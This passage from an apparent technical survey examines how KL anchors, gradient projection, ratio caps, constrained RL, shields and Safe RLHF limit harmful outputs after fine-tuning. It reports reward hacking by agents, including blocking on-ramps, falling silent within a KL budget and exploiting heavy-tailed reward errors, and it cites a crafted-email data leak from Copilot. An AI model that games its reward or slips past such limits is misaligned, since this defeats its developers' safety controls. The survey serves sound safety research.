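SafeGrad, the method of Yi and colleagues, changes the direction of each step. At every step it computes two gradients, $u$ from the user's data and $s$ from a small set of trusted safety prompts. The second comes from the loss $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi_w)$ on those prompts. If the two point in opposing directions, meaning that $u \cdot s < 0$, the method removes the opposing part. With $\hat s = s/\|s\|$ for the safety gradient scaled to length 1, what remains of the user's gradient is

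$$v = u - (u \cdot \hat s)\,\hat s.$$

For example, if $s = (1, 0)$ and $u = (-0.5, 1)$, then $v = (0, 1)$. The training step uses the combined gradient $v + \rho\, s$, where $\rho$ sets the weight of the safety prompts.

In the test where Lisa produced 44.5% unsafe replies, SafeGrad produced 4.2%. Across all five shares of harmful data, SafeGrad averaged 4.0% unsafe replies, compared with 49.4% for plain fine-tuning, and task accuracy fell by only 0.6 points. With just ten safety prompts, it did almost as well, at 4.6%. Replacing the KL loss with training on standard refusals to the same ten prompts raised the rate to 31.5%. The full method used nearly four times as much GPU memory-time as plain fine-tuning.

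Removing the opposing part guarantees only that, to first order, the user's data does not raise the alignment loss on the prompts in that batch. The experiments used the AdamW optimizer, which rescales each weight's step separately, so the actual step may not keep the right angle that the projection created. The harmful examples, safety prompts and test requests all came from versions of one dataset, which favors a method that relies on the safety prompts to represent the harm.

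Findings also differ on how often the gradients conflict. Yi and colleagues found almost no conflict on clean data, where the cosine between the two gradients was 0.02, but it fell to $-0.16$ when all the data was harmful. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found that even harmless mathematics and code mostly gave gradients opposed to safety. If so, the projection would also remove part of what the model could learn from harmless data.

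*Beyond Average Safety* (2026) tested SafeGrad on Qwen-3.5-4B with 5% to 50% poisoned data, and it helped much less. The 90th-percentile harm score rose from 0.738 before this fine-tuning to between 0.825 and 0.894 with SafeGrad, and to between 0.844 and 0.945 with plain fine-tuning. A KL anchor can only keep a model close to its reference, and the reference here already scored badly.

### Choosing the anchor, the strength and the data

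The anchor should be the assessed reference model and stay fixed until the developer has assessed another version. Anchoring Llama-2-7B to its base model from before safety training would pull it toward a model that answers two thirds of harmful requests. A model trained to imitate a trusted one is also a risky anchor. Cohen and colleagues prove that a policy can be arbitrarily close to the imitator while its KL divergence from the trusted policy is infinite, because the imitator may give a small probability to an action the trusted policy never takes.

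Penalty strengths don't transfer between methods because the penalties have different units. *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (2026) tried 1, 0.1 and 0.01 for Lisa and used 0.1. SafeGrad's default is 1. PACT's is 3, and strengths above 5 began to interfere with the task. Even within one method, the right strength depends on the size of the rewards and the amount of data. A safer approach is to choose a maximum distance from the reference model, then adjust the strength after each update to stay within it.

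The data for measuring closeness needs both requests that would elicit the specified harm and a broad sample of ordinary requests. For the harmful requests, the developer should compare the models on the reference model's own replies, since a harmful reply supplied by a user can corrupt the comparison.

If an anchor is too strong, the model learns too little. Accuracy on the new task stays near its starting value, as it did for the first-token constraint on mathematics, or ends well below what plain fine-tuning reaches. An anchor measured on the wrong data is harder to notice, because the measured distance stays small while the model changes on other inputs. To detect this, the developer can track the KL divergence every night on both the anchoring data and a second set of requests, of kinds the anchoring data leaves out. If the divergence stays flat on the anchoring data but rises on the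 second set, the model is drifting on requests the anchor doesn't cover.

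## What a KL limit says about rare harmful outputs

A KL limit restricts the average change in a model's replies, and a harm that occurs once in a million replies adds almost nothing to that average. How well the limit protects against such harms depends on its size, the order of the two models in the formula, and the requests on which the developer measures the divergence.

### The divergence and its two orders

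For a given request, let $P$ be the updated model's distribution over replies and $Q$ the reference model's. The KL divergence of $P$ from $Q$ is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_y P(y)\,\ln\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

The logarithm is positive for replies that became more likely and negative for those that became less likely. The formula averages it over replies drawn from $P$, and the result is zero only if the two distributions are identical. $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$ averages over replies drawn from $Q$ instead.

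Suppose an update raises the rate of a harmful reply from one in a million to one in a hundred and leaves the relative probabilities of all other replies unchanged. If $P$ is the updated model and $Q$ is the reference model, $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$ is 0.082 nats, while $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$ is 0.010. The second is smaller because it averages over the reference model's replies, which almost never include the harmful one. In this section, a KL limit of $\varepsilon$ means $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) \le \varepsilon$, the order that RLHF uses.

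### From a limit on KL to a limit on harm

Let $q$ be the reference model's harmful-output rate and $p$ the updated model's. The KL divergence splits exactly into three parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \mathrm{kl}(p\,\|\,q) + p\,\mathrm{KL}(P_H\,\|\,Q_H) + (1-p)\,\mathrm{KL}(P_S\,\|\,Q_S),$$

where $P_H$ and $Q_H$ are the distributions among harmful replies only, $P_S$ and $Q_S$ are those among the rest, and

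$$\mathrm{kl}(p\,\|\,q) = p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

is the divergence that remains if one records only whether each reply was harmful. The other two parts are never negative, so $\mathrm{kl}(p\,\|\,q) \le \varepsilon$. This is a case of the data-processing inequality: merging outcomes can't increase the divergence. A model reaches the bound if it makes every harmful reply likelier by the same factor and every other reply less likely by the same factor.

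Solving for the largest $p$ with $q$ at one in a million gives these limits for the nightly assistant, which sends a million replies a day:

| KL limit for a whole reply (nats) | Largest harmful-output rate | Harmful replies per day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0000004 | 0.0002% | 2 |
| 0.01 | 0.16% | 1,570 |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 11,900 |
| 1 | 9.5% | 95,100 |
| 5 | 41% | 411,000 |

The bound is weak because the formula uses the logarithm of the increase in a reply's probability, weighted by how often the reply occurs. If a harmful reply goes from one in a million to one in a thousand, it adds $\ln 1{,}000 \approx 6.9$ nats each time it occurs, which averages to about 0.007 nats per reply. A limit of $\ln(1/q) \approx 13.8$ nats or more allows a harmful reply every time.

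Developers often quote the KL divergence per token, which makes it look smaller than the divergence of a whole reply. The divergence of a whole reply is the expected sum over its tokens. At 0.01 nats per token, a reply of 500 tokens has a divergence of 5 nats, so the last row of the table applies.

Averaging over requests can hide harm in the same way. In the earlier example, 100 of the assistant's million daily requests seek the specified harm, and the reference model answers one of them. If an update made the assistant answer all 100, the divergence on those requests would be $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$ nats, but the average over the day's traffic would be only 0.00046 nats. A limit of 0.01 nats on the harm-seeking requests alone would hold the share answered to 2.7%, or about three a day. A KL limit therefore protects far better when the developer applies it separately to requests where harm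 is likely, which requires a way to recognize them.

### Other ways to measure the change

Other measures of distance obey the same inequality, so each gives its own bound on $p$. Total variation is the largest difference in probability that the two models give to any set of replies. The chi-squared divergence,

$$\chi^2(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_y \frac{(P(y)-Q(y))^2}{Q(y)},$$

charges for the size of the increase itself, where KL charges for its logarithm. A cap on the likelihood ratio requires $P(y) \le c\,Q(y)$ for every reply $y$. Summing over the harmful replies gives $p \le cq$ directly.

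The table shows the largest number of harmful replies per million that each limit allows. The last column is for a reference model that gives harmful replies a hundredth as often.

| Limit | Bound on $p$ | $q$ = 1 in a million | $q$ = 1 in 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) \le 0.01$ | $\mathrm{kl}(p\,\|\,q) \le 0.01$ | 1,570 | 955 |
| $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) \le 0.01$ | about $1-e^{-0.01}$ | 9,960 | 9,950 |
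| Total variation $\le 0.01$ | $q + 0.01$ | 10,001 | 10,000 |
| $\chi^2(P\,\|\,Q) \le 0.01$ | about $q + \sqrt{0.01\,q}$ | 101 | 10 |
| Likelihood ratio $\le 2$ | $2q$ | 2 | 0.02 |

The measures use different scales, so a limit of 0.01 is not equally strict in every row, but the last two columns can still be compared within each row. If the reference model is a hundred times safer, the guarantee for the updated model improves a hundredfold under the ratio cap, tenfold under a chi-squared limit, less than twofold under the usual KL limit, and hardly at all under total variation or the reversed KL.

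Limiting total variation has another problem. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximize the reward, even if the reference policy is perfectly trustworthy. So if the reward is wrong, all the probability that the limit lets the agent shift goes to the behavior that the error favors.

### Capping the ratio

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed an agent built around a ratio cap. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, her "quantilizer" ranks the actions of a base distribution by expected utility and picks at random from the top share of them. If it picks from the top 10%, each of those actions becomes ten times as likely as before and the others become impossible. The expected harm from anything the utility function overlooks is therefore at most ten times what it would be under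 the base distribution. For the top 1%, the factor is 100.

A quantilizer that samples from the top 10% of its base policy's actions has a KL divergence of $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ nats from that base. If the base causes a harm once in a million actions, the quantilizer causes it at most ten times in a million. Another policy with the same divergence from the base could cause it 20% of the time.

Best-of-$N$ sampling similarly caps the chance of a harmful reply. The system draws $N$ replies from the reference model and sends the one that a reward model scores highest. It can send a harmful reply only if at least one of the $N$ is harmful, which has probability at most $Nq$. This bound holds for any way of choosing among the replies. The developer of the nightly assistant could therefore freeze the language model and let the ratings train only the scorer. With $N = 4$, the assistant would give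 at most four harmful replies a day on average, even if every rating came from an attacker. This would take four times the computation and limit the assistant to replies that the reference model can produce.

This cap need not reduce reward much. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) derives the highest reward that any policy can reach at a given KL divergence and compares three methods with that limit on a safety task and a summarization task. Best-of-$N$ came close to the limit, while PPO and GRPO, two reinforcement learning algorithms that change the weights, remained well below it. A larger $N$ isn't always better, though. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that under best-of-$N$ and related methods the true reward first rises and then falls, because selection increasingly favors replies that the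 scorer overrates. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) addresses this by lowering the scores of replies that are unusual for the model, where the scorer is least reliable.

A developer can also impose a cap on a model whose weights have changed. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, start from a safe policy, an optimized policy and a risk that the user is willing to accept. The method has three steps:

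1. Run the safe policy and record which of its actions violate the constraint.
2. Estimate the risk of candidate policies by weighting each recorded action by how much likelier the candidate makes it. Choose the loosest ratio threshold for which the estimated risk, with a margin for sampling error, stays acceptable.
3. In deployment, draw actions from the optimized policy and reject some of those whose ratio exceeds the threshold.

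In tests on designing biological molecules, moderate risk control improved results because the optimizer wasted fewer trials on infeasible designs. For a harm with a probability of one in a million, the safe policy's records would contain almost no violations to calibrate on, so the developer would have to rely on the bound $p \le cq$ instead.

If the system draws again after each rejection and only a share $Z$ of draws passes, a reply can become up to $c/Z$ times as likely as under the reference model. If the system instead sends the reference model's reply after a rejection, this ratio never exceeds $c+1$. With that fallback and $c = 2$, the nightly assistant would give at most three harmful replies a day. But a cap this tight also blocks much of what the update taught, since a model 5 nats from its reference typically produces replies with ratios far above 2.

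The cap has to cover the whole course of action that can cause harm, because caps on individual steps multiply. A cap of 2 on each token allows a 500-token reply to become up to $2^{500}$ times as likely. If a harm needs a particular combination of three replies, a cap of 10 on each reply allows that combination to become up to 1,000 times as likely. MIRI notes that Taylor found quantilizers to behave poorly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad results.

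### Chi-squared limits on where an agent ends up

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue for the chi-squared divergence for a different reason. They begin by noting that designers choose an imperfect reward because it tracks the true goal under ordinary behavior. In a traffic simulation, for example, average speed is a good stand-in for short commutes as long as people drive normally. An agent trained to maximize average speed learned to block the on-ramps so that cars already on the highway moved freely. Human drivers almost never do this, so average speed had tracked commute time until then.

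Their theorem covers a stand-in reward whose correlation with the true reward is $r$ under the reference policy. If $G$ is the gain in the stand-in and $G^*$ the gain in the true reward, each in standard deviations under the reference policy, then

$$G^* \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(G - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

With $r = 0.9$ and a divergence of 1, the average true reward is certain to improve if the stand-in's average improves by more than 0.44 standard deviations. The same divergence would still allow the rate of a harm to rise from one in a million to about 1,000 in a million.

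The divergence in the theorem compares how often each policy reaches each situation and takes each action there (its occupancy measure). Limiting only how much the choice of action changes in each situation is weaker, because small changes add up. In a simulation of insulin dosing, an agent's actions stayed close to the reference policy's, with slightly less insulin at each step, but the patient's glucose ended far outside the healthy range.

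The table shows the true reward (higher is better) in three of their environments. Each figure is the median of five runs, and the traffic and insulin figures are in thousands.

| | Traffic | Insulin | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| No limit | −57.38 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared penalty on occupancy | −1.15 | −47.6 | 16.94 |

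For a chatbot that gives a single reply, the two kinds of limit are the same, so the last column compares only KL with chi-squared. That difference is small, less than the variation among the KL runs. For an agent that acts over many steps, as in the insulin task, measuring occupancy made a larger difference than the choice between KL and chi-squared. Laidlaw and colleagues chose the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, but a developer couldn't observe the true reward in real use.

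### When the reference only imitates what the developer trusts

A language model trained to imitate people may be less trustworthy than they are. A policy that stays close to the imitator need not be close to the person, because KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality. Suppose a trusted person never takes a certain action. Training an imitator minimizes $\mathrm{KL}(\text{person}\,\|\,\text{imitator})$, which increases only slightly if the imitator occasionally takes that action. An imitator within 0.01 nats of the person can therefore take it 1% of the time. Reinforcement learning that stays within 0.01 nats of the imitator can then raise this to 2.7%.

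Cohen and colleagues prove that more training data does little to close this gap. The theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every program that could have produced the person's past actions and gives shorter programs more weight, halving the weight for each extra bit. The argument has four steps:

1. Take any program that fits the past actions. Another program behaves identically until some event that has never happened, and from then on pursues the highest reward.
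2. The second program is longer by $\Delta$ bits, enough to describe the event, the reward and a search for good actions. It starts with at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the first program's weight.
3. Before the event, both programs make the same predictions, so no amount of data can separate them.
4. Once the event occurs, the imitator therefore still gives reward-seeking behavior a share of at least $2^{-\Delta}$. An agent that switches to it incurs a KL divergence of at most $\Delta$ bits, about $0.69\,\Delta$ nats, over its whole lifetime.

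More data helps only by reducing the number of simple events that have never happened. The complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come provably grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Similarly, self-driving cars keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

Their simulated teacher, built on the language model Mixtral-8x7B, stopped speaking under a KL limit of 20 nats. A limit of 10 nats ruled out complete silence, but the teacher still used almost all of it to move toward silence, and an automated judge preferred the original model 84.7% of the time. A limit of $\varepsilon$ nats lets an agent do with certainty anything that the base model does with probability $e^{-\varepsilon}$, which at 10 nats is one in 22,026. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 of the conversations Mixtral had learned from contained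 a teacher who kept answering with silence. If they are right, the base model overestimated the probability of this simple behavior, and the agent exploited the error.

Their remedy is an imitator that takes the lowest probability any plausible model of the person gives to each action. Suppose three models of the person remain plausible:

| | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
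| Model 2 | 85% | 15% | 0% |
| Model 3 | 92% | 8% | 0% |
| Pessimistic imitator | 85% | 8% | 0% |

The imitator's probabilities add up to 93%, and it asks a person for help the other 7% of the time. As long as the true model is among the plausible ones, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does, so any policy within $\varepsilon$ nats of the imitator is also within $\varepsilon$ nats of the person. The imitator asks for help less often over time. No one yet knows how to compute such an imitator at a practical scale, and Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse a small ensemble of models as a substitute where mistakes could be catastrophic.

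The developer of the nightly assistant is in a better position than in the theorem's setting, because the reference is the same model that testers assessed, including any rare behavior it has. But testers assess it only in situations they can think of, and the theorem is about events that nobody has seen.

### Reward errors with heavy tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes another way a KL penalty can fail, which depends on how often the reward model makes extreme errors. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of a value above $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential in $t$.

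Suppose the reward's error exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^2$. A policy that raises the chance of an error above one million from $10^{-12}$ to $10^{-5}$ increases its average reward by at least 10, with a KL divergence of only about 0.00015 nats. Raising the chance of an error above one billion to $10^{-8}$ also increases the average by at least 10, with a divergence of about 0.0000002 nats. If the error instead exceeds $t$ with probability $e^{-t}$, a light tail, raising either chance to the same level requires about 10 nats.

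If the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, a policy can get arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence from the base model, without being any more useful. Weakening the KL penalty leads to better policies when the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, but Kwa and colleagues expect real errors to depend on the true value.

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, to see which case applies. The scores were mostly consistent with light tails, though one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for text with an extreme score. If 1% of replies had used the highest-scoring text they found, the KL divergence would have been 13.35 nats and the average reward would have risen by only 0.026. They conclude that current reward models probably don't have this problem but that future sources of reward might.

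Bounding the reward restores a cap on how much more likely any reply can become. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, as when a thumbs-down counts as 0 and a thumbs-up as 1, the exact solution of the RLHF objective with penalty strength $\beta$ makes no reply more than $e^{1/\beta}$ times as likely as before. At $\beta = 1$ the factor is 2.7, so an assistant that gave one harmful reply a day would give at most about three. At $\beta = 0.1$ the factor is 22,026.

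### How much the worst case matters

These results describe what a limit permits, and an actual update may do much less. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem concerns an unrealistic learner. Their experiment confirmed that an agent can redirect a model to a simple behavior with a small KL divergence, but not that the policies with the highest reward are simple. They also argue for KL over other measures because an outcome that is impossible under the reference model stays impossible under any finite KL limit. This helps with a tool call that ordinary code blocks for both models, but not with text, since a language model gives every sequence of tokens a nonzero probability.

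A stronger reply is that the harmful output need not be what the reward favors. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that, at the exact optimum, the change in the average of any quantity is its covariance, under the reference model, with the normalized factor $e^{r/\beta}$. For the harmful-output rate this gives

$$p = q\;\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta} \mid \text{harmful}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]},$$

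where both averages are over the reference model's replies. If every harmful reply scores one point below the others and $\beta = 1$, the rate falls to 37% of its old value, however loose the KL limit.

The average of $e^{r/\beta}$ depends heavily on the highest scores, however. Suppose 99% of harmful replies score two points below ordinary ones, but the reward model mistakenly scores the other 1% ten points above. Harmful replies still score well below ordinary ones on average, yet the harmful-output rate grows 220-fold, with a KL divergence of about 0.002 nats. The developer therefore has to look for the harmful replies with the highest scores, as well as checking the average.

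Actual training also differs from the exact optimum. If PPO and GRPO get less reward than is possible at a given divergence, some of the divergence comes from changes that the reward does not favor, and those could include more harm. Training on the reward also does not reliably reduce rare harm. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, note that standard reinforcement learning directly lowers the probability of a bad output only when the model happens to produce it. In a toy test with two-token replies, where they could calculate the total probability of bad outputs exactly, standard methods cut it quickly at first and then made little progress. Their method, which trains a second model to find bad outputs, lowered that probability much further at almost the same average reward. If the nightly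 assistant trained on 10,000 rated replies each night, a harm that occurs in one reply in a million would appear in the data about once in a hundred nights.

Recent tests confirm that learners move far from the reference when the reward allows it, but these tests measure average quality, not rare harm. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on instructions that a program can check. The share of constraints satisfied rose from 22% to 41%, but a quality score fell from 3.98 to 2.16 and the replies' log-likelihood under a reference model fell from −1.50 to −5.91. Rewarding only replies whose likelihood lay within a set range kept quality at 4.01, but the share of constraints satisfied was only 29%. Without the range's upper limit, the model learned to write replies that were very likely under the reference model, and quality fell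 to 3.51.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) uses KL divergence differently, alongside a direct constraint on the unwanted behavior. Among all policies that flatter users no more than the base model does, it selects the one closest in KL to the RLHF optimum, the best policy for the reward.

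## Constrained reinforcement learning with a limit on harm

A KL limit restricts every change in the replies, harmful or not. Constrained reinforcement learning limits the harm itself. Its usual form, the constrained Markov decision process, gives each action a cost as well as a reward. The learner looks for the policy with the highest expected reward whose expected cost stays within a limit $d$:

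$$\max_\pi\; J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le d.$$

Here $r_t$ and $c_t$ are the reward and cost at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a cost 100 steps ahead counts 37% as much as an immediate one. An assistant that answers each request separately takes one step per request. If a harmful reply costs 1 and any other reply costs 0, the expected cost is the harmful-output rate, and the constraint is a safety specification that limits this rate.

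### The multiplier as a price

The Lagrangian method replaces the limit with an adjustable penalty. It alternates between two steps:

1. Improve the policy on the objective $J(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_C(\pi) - d)$, where $\lambda$ is the multiplier.
2. Measure the new policy's cost and set $\lambda \leftarrow \max(0,\; \lambda + \alpha\,(J_C(\pi) - d))$, where $\alpha$ is a step size.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as a learned penalty for violating the constraint. Unlike a constant penalty, it rises as long as the cost exceeds the limit.

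However, the price responds late. Suppose the limit is 25, each update changes the cost by $5 - \lambda$, and $\alpha = 0.1$. If the cost starts at 5 and the price at zero, the cost exceeds the limit at update 5, when the price is only 0.5, and peaks at 41 at update 9. It falls back under the limit at update 14, but the price is then about 10, twice the level that would hold the cost steady. The cost therefore keeps falling to 9, the price drops to zero, and the cost exceeds the limit again at update 24.

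In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) trace the oscillation to this update rule, a form of integral control that reacts only to accumulated error. They add a term for the current excess and another for its trend. In the example above, adding half the current excess to the multiplier lowers the peak from 41 to 32.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, go further. Their rule also estimates disturbances from the cost signal and moves the target gradually from the current cost to the limit. They measured how often agents broke the limit while learning two simulated driving tasks:

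| | PPO, pushing | PPO, racing | TRPO, pushing | TRPO, racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard price | 68% | 81% | 55% | 64% |
| With current excess and trend | 62% | 72% | 45% | 49% |
| New rule | 42% | 47% | 29% | 34% |

Even the best combination exceeded the limit in more than a quarter of measurements. Proofs for the standard method guarantee a policy within the limit only once learning has converged. If a deployed system should never stop learning, as Behdin and colleagues argue, its learning may never converge.

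Raising the penalty in advance can also make the agent less useful. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adjusts the penalty multiplier during deployment and caps it at the largest tested value that keeps average return above 75% of the return without a penalty. The cap keeps the agent useful, but a large enough reward can still outweigh the penalty.

### Constrained policy optimization

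Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, wanted every policy along the way to stay close to the limit. Their method, CPO, adds a cost constraint to the trust-region step:

$$J_C(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi_k,\, a \sim \pi}\big[A_C(s,a)\big] \le d, \qquad \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi_k}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k) \le \delta.$$

The cost advantage $A_C(s,a)$ is the extra cost that follows from taking action $a$ in state $s$ instead of acting as the current policy $\pi_k$ would. Each update works as follows:

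1. Run the current policy and estimate its reward, its cost and the effect of small changes on both.
2. If a step inside the trust region can meet the cost limit, propose the one with the most reward. This computes the price afresh, so it has no lag.
3. If no such step exists, propose one that only lowers the cost.
4. Shorten the step until the estimates satisfy both constraints.

The estimate uses states that the current policy reaches, and the new policy may reach others. Achiam and colleagues bound the resulting error:

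$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\;\gamma\;\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest expected cost advantage of the new policy in any state, in absolute value. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\delta = 0.01$ and $\epsilon = 1$, the excess is $0.1414 \times 0.99 / 0.0001 \approx 1{,}400$. But if each step costs at most 1, the total discounted cost can't exceed $1/(1-0.99) = 100$, so the bound rules nothing out. At the paper's own setting of $\gamma = 0.995$, the excess is about 5,600 against a maximum of 200. To bring it down to 1 at $\gamma = 0.99$, the developer would need a KL limit of about $5 \times 10^{-9}$ nats, two million times smaller.

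The measured violations were far smaller. CPO kept the cost almost exactly at the limit in the simplest simulated tasks and close to it on the harder robots. The limits were 5 and 10 in the tasks where robots ran in circles. CPO stayed this close partly because, on most tasks, it left a safety margin by constraining the cost plus a learned prediction that the robot would soon enter an unsafe area. A Lagrangian learner with the same trust region also kept roughly to the limit on a four-legged robot until around iteration 350. Then the robot learned to run, and the cost spiked before the Lagrange multiplier had risen enough to control it. A deployed model that starts well within its limit could fail the same way when it acquires a new skill.

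CPO did less well in later comparisons. Stooke and colleagues note that simple Lagrangian methods matched or beat it in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. In the *GUARD* benchmark (2023), Lagrangian methods were the safest overall but struggled to earn reward with robot arms. CPO-type methods kept their reward but were less safe on complex robots. In a car-driving test in *Saute RL* (2022), CPO's average cost per episode was 16.75, and a tenth of its episodes had a cost of 53 or more. A learner with no constraint averaged 19.88.

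For an assistant that answers each request separately, $\gamma = 0$ and the excess in the bound disappears, because changing the policy doesn't change which requests arrive. The remaining error comes from estimating the cost, which is hard when harm is rare. The excess remains for an agent that sends emails or edits files over hundreds of steps.

### Shields that block actions

A shield is a rule, usually in ordinary code, that checks each action before it takes effect:

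$$a_{\text{executed}} = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } a \in S(s),\\ b(s) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $S(s)$ is the set of permitted actions in state $s$ and $b(s)$ is a safe fallback. Because the rule applies whatever policy proposed the action, online learning may change every weight without weakening it.

The permitted set must account for the later consequences of each action. A car traveling at 20 meters per second that can brake at 5 meters per second squared needs 40 meters to stop, so a shield that blocks only collisions due within the next second would act too late. To determine which actions to permit, the developer starts with the unsafe states, adds every state in which all actions could lead to one of them, and repeats this until no more states qualify. The shield then permits only actions that cannot lead to any state in this expanded unsafe set. This method requires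 a model of the environment, which exists for a grid world but not for a conversation.

For language-model agents, shields work best on tool calls. Qi and colleagues recommend checks both before and after each one. They cite a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, since patched, that let a crafted email make the assistant leak data without the user clicking anything. Code that checks where data is going could block such a leak even if the email had fooled the model.

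A limit on single actions doesn't limit their total. The earlier refund tool, which caps each payment at the price paid, would still let an agent refund every order in full. A shield that also keeps a running total and blocks refunds beyond \$5,000 a day limits the daily loss under any policy. *Saute RL* uses a related idea during learning, adding the remaining safety budget to what the agent observes. In the driving test, at least 99% of its episodes had zero cost, and its task score was 2.81 compared with 2.91 for CPO.

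No simple rule can decide whether a paragraph gives dangerous advice, so a developer who wants to apply a shield to generated text has to use a trained classifier, which makes mistakes. A shield can also hide deterioration, since the policy behind it may propose worse actions while the executed ones stay safe. A rising share of blocked actions after an update is therefore a reason to investigate.

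### Safe RLHF and its successors

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied the Lagrangian method to language models. People ranked pairs of replies separately for helpfulness and for harmlessness, and marked each reply as safe or unsafe. The team used these labels to train a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model whose score should be positive for harmful replies and negative for safe ones.

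"Safe RLHF" first defines the constraint as a harm score of at most zero for every reply to every prompt. Because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this, the method limits the average score instead, with an adjustable margin. Over three rounds of training, human judges found that the share of harmful replies on a test set fell from 53.08% for the starting model, Alpaca-7B, to 2.45%. Helpfulness also improved. Seven fixed penalty weights, from 0.01 to 100, all gave a worse balance of helpfulness and harmlessness than a weight adjusted during training.

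A policy can meet a limit on average cost and still produce harmful replies, because safe replies can offset harmful ones. Suppose 10% of replies are harmful with a cost of 5, and the rest are safe with a cost of −1. The average is −0.4, which satisfies a limit of zero. Assigning a cost of 1 to harmful replies and 0 to all others prevents this offsetting, but it doesn't distinguish mild harm from severe harm.

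Successors have changed how the limit works:

- According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) replaces the average constraint with one that holds with high probability, and a 2026 method called RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs. The 2026 paper's own method freezes the model and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model writes its reply.
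- *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty instead of a moving price.
- *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the approach to models that take images as well as text.

A fixed penalty can give a bound if it applies only to the excess over the limit. Consider the objective

$$J(\pi) - \lambda\,\max(0,\; J_C(\pi) - d).$$

If the average rewards of any two policies differ by at most $R$ and some policy meets the limit, the best policy for this objective exceeds the limit by at most $R/\lambda$. Any larger excess would lose more through the penalty than it could gain in reward. With $R = 10$ and $\lambda = 1{,}000$, the excess is at most 0.01. The bound assumes that training finds the best policy, which no one can guarantee for a large language model.

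### Keeping the old policy unless the data favor the new one

High-confidence policy improvement tests an update before deploying it. The system keeps the old policy unless the data show, at a stated confidence, that the new one is no worse. A simple version has four steps:

1. Collect $n$ replies $y_i$ from the old policy, with ratings $r_i$ between 0 and 1.
2. Choose a candidate policy using separate data.
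3. Estimate its improvement as $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (w_i - 1)\,r_i$, where $w_i$ is how many times as likely the candidate is to give reply $y_i$.
4. Subtract a margin for sampling error, and deploy the candidate only if the result is at least zero.

If the candidate makes no reply more than $c$ times as likely, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of $c\sqrt{\ln(1/\beta)/(2n)}$ for a failure probability of $\beta$. With $c = 2$, 10,000 ratings and 99% confidence, the margin is 0.030. The system would therefore reject a candidate with an estimated gain of 0.02, even though the candidate might be a real improvement. A million ratings would cut the margin to 0.003.

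Rare harm makes the test much harder to pass. Suppose the nightly assistant's candidate gives one harmful reply per million, the same rate as the reference model. To show with 99% confidence that the rate has not doubled, the developer would have to check about 11 million of the candidate's replies, and the candidate would still pass only slightly more than half the time. If it fails, the safe default is to learn nothing. As with an anchor, the candidate should be compared with the reference model, not the previous night's version.

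### What each guarantee covers

A guarantee has to specify when the limit holds and what it covers. CPO's bound, for example, applies at each update, but only to the average cost.

| The limit holds | Method | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| At convergence | Lagrangian | Any number of violations while learning |
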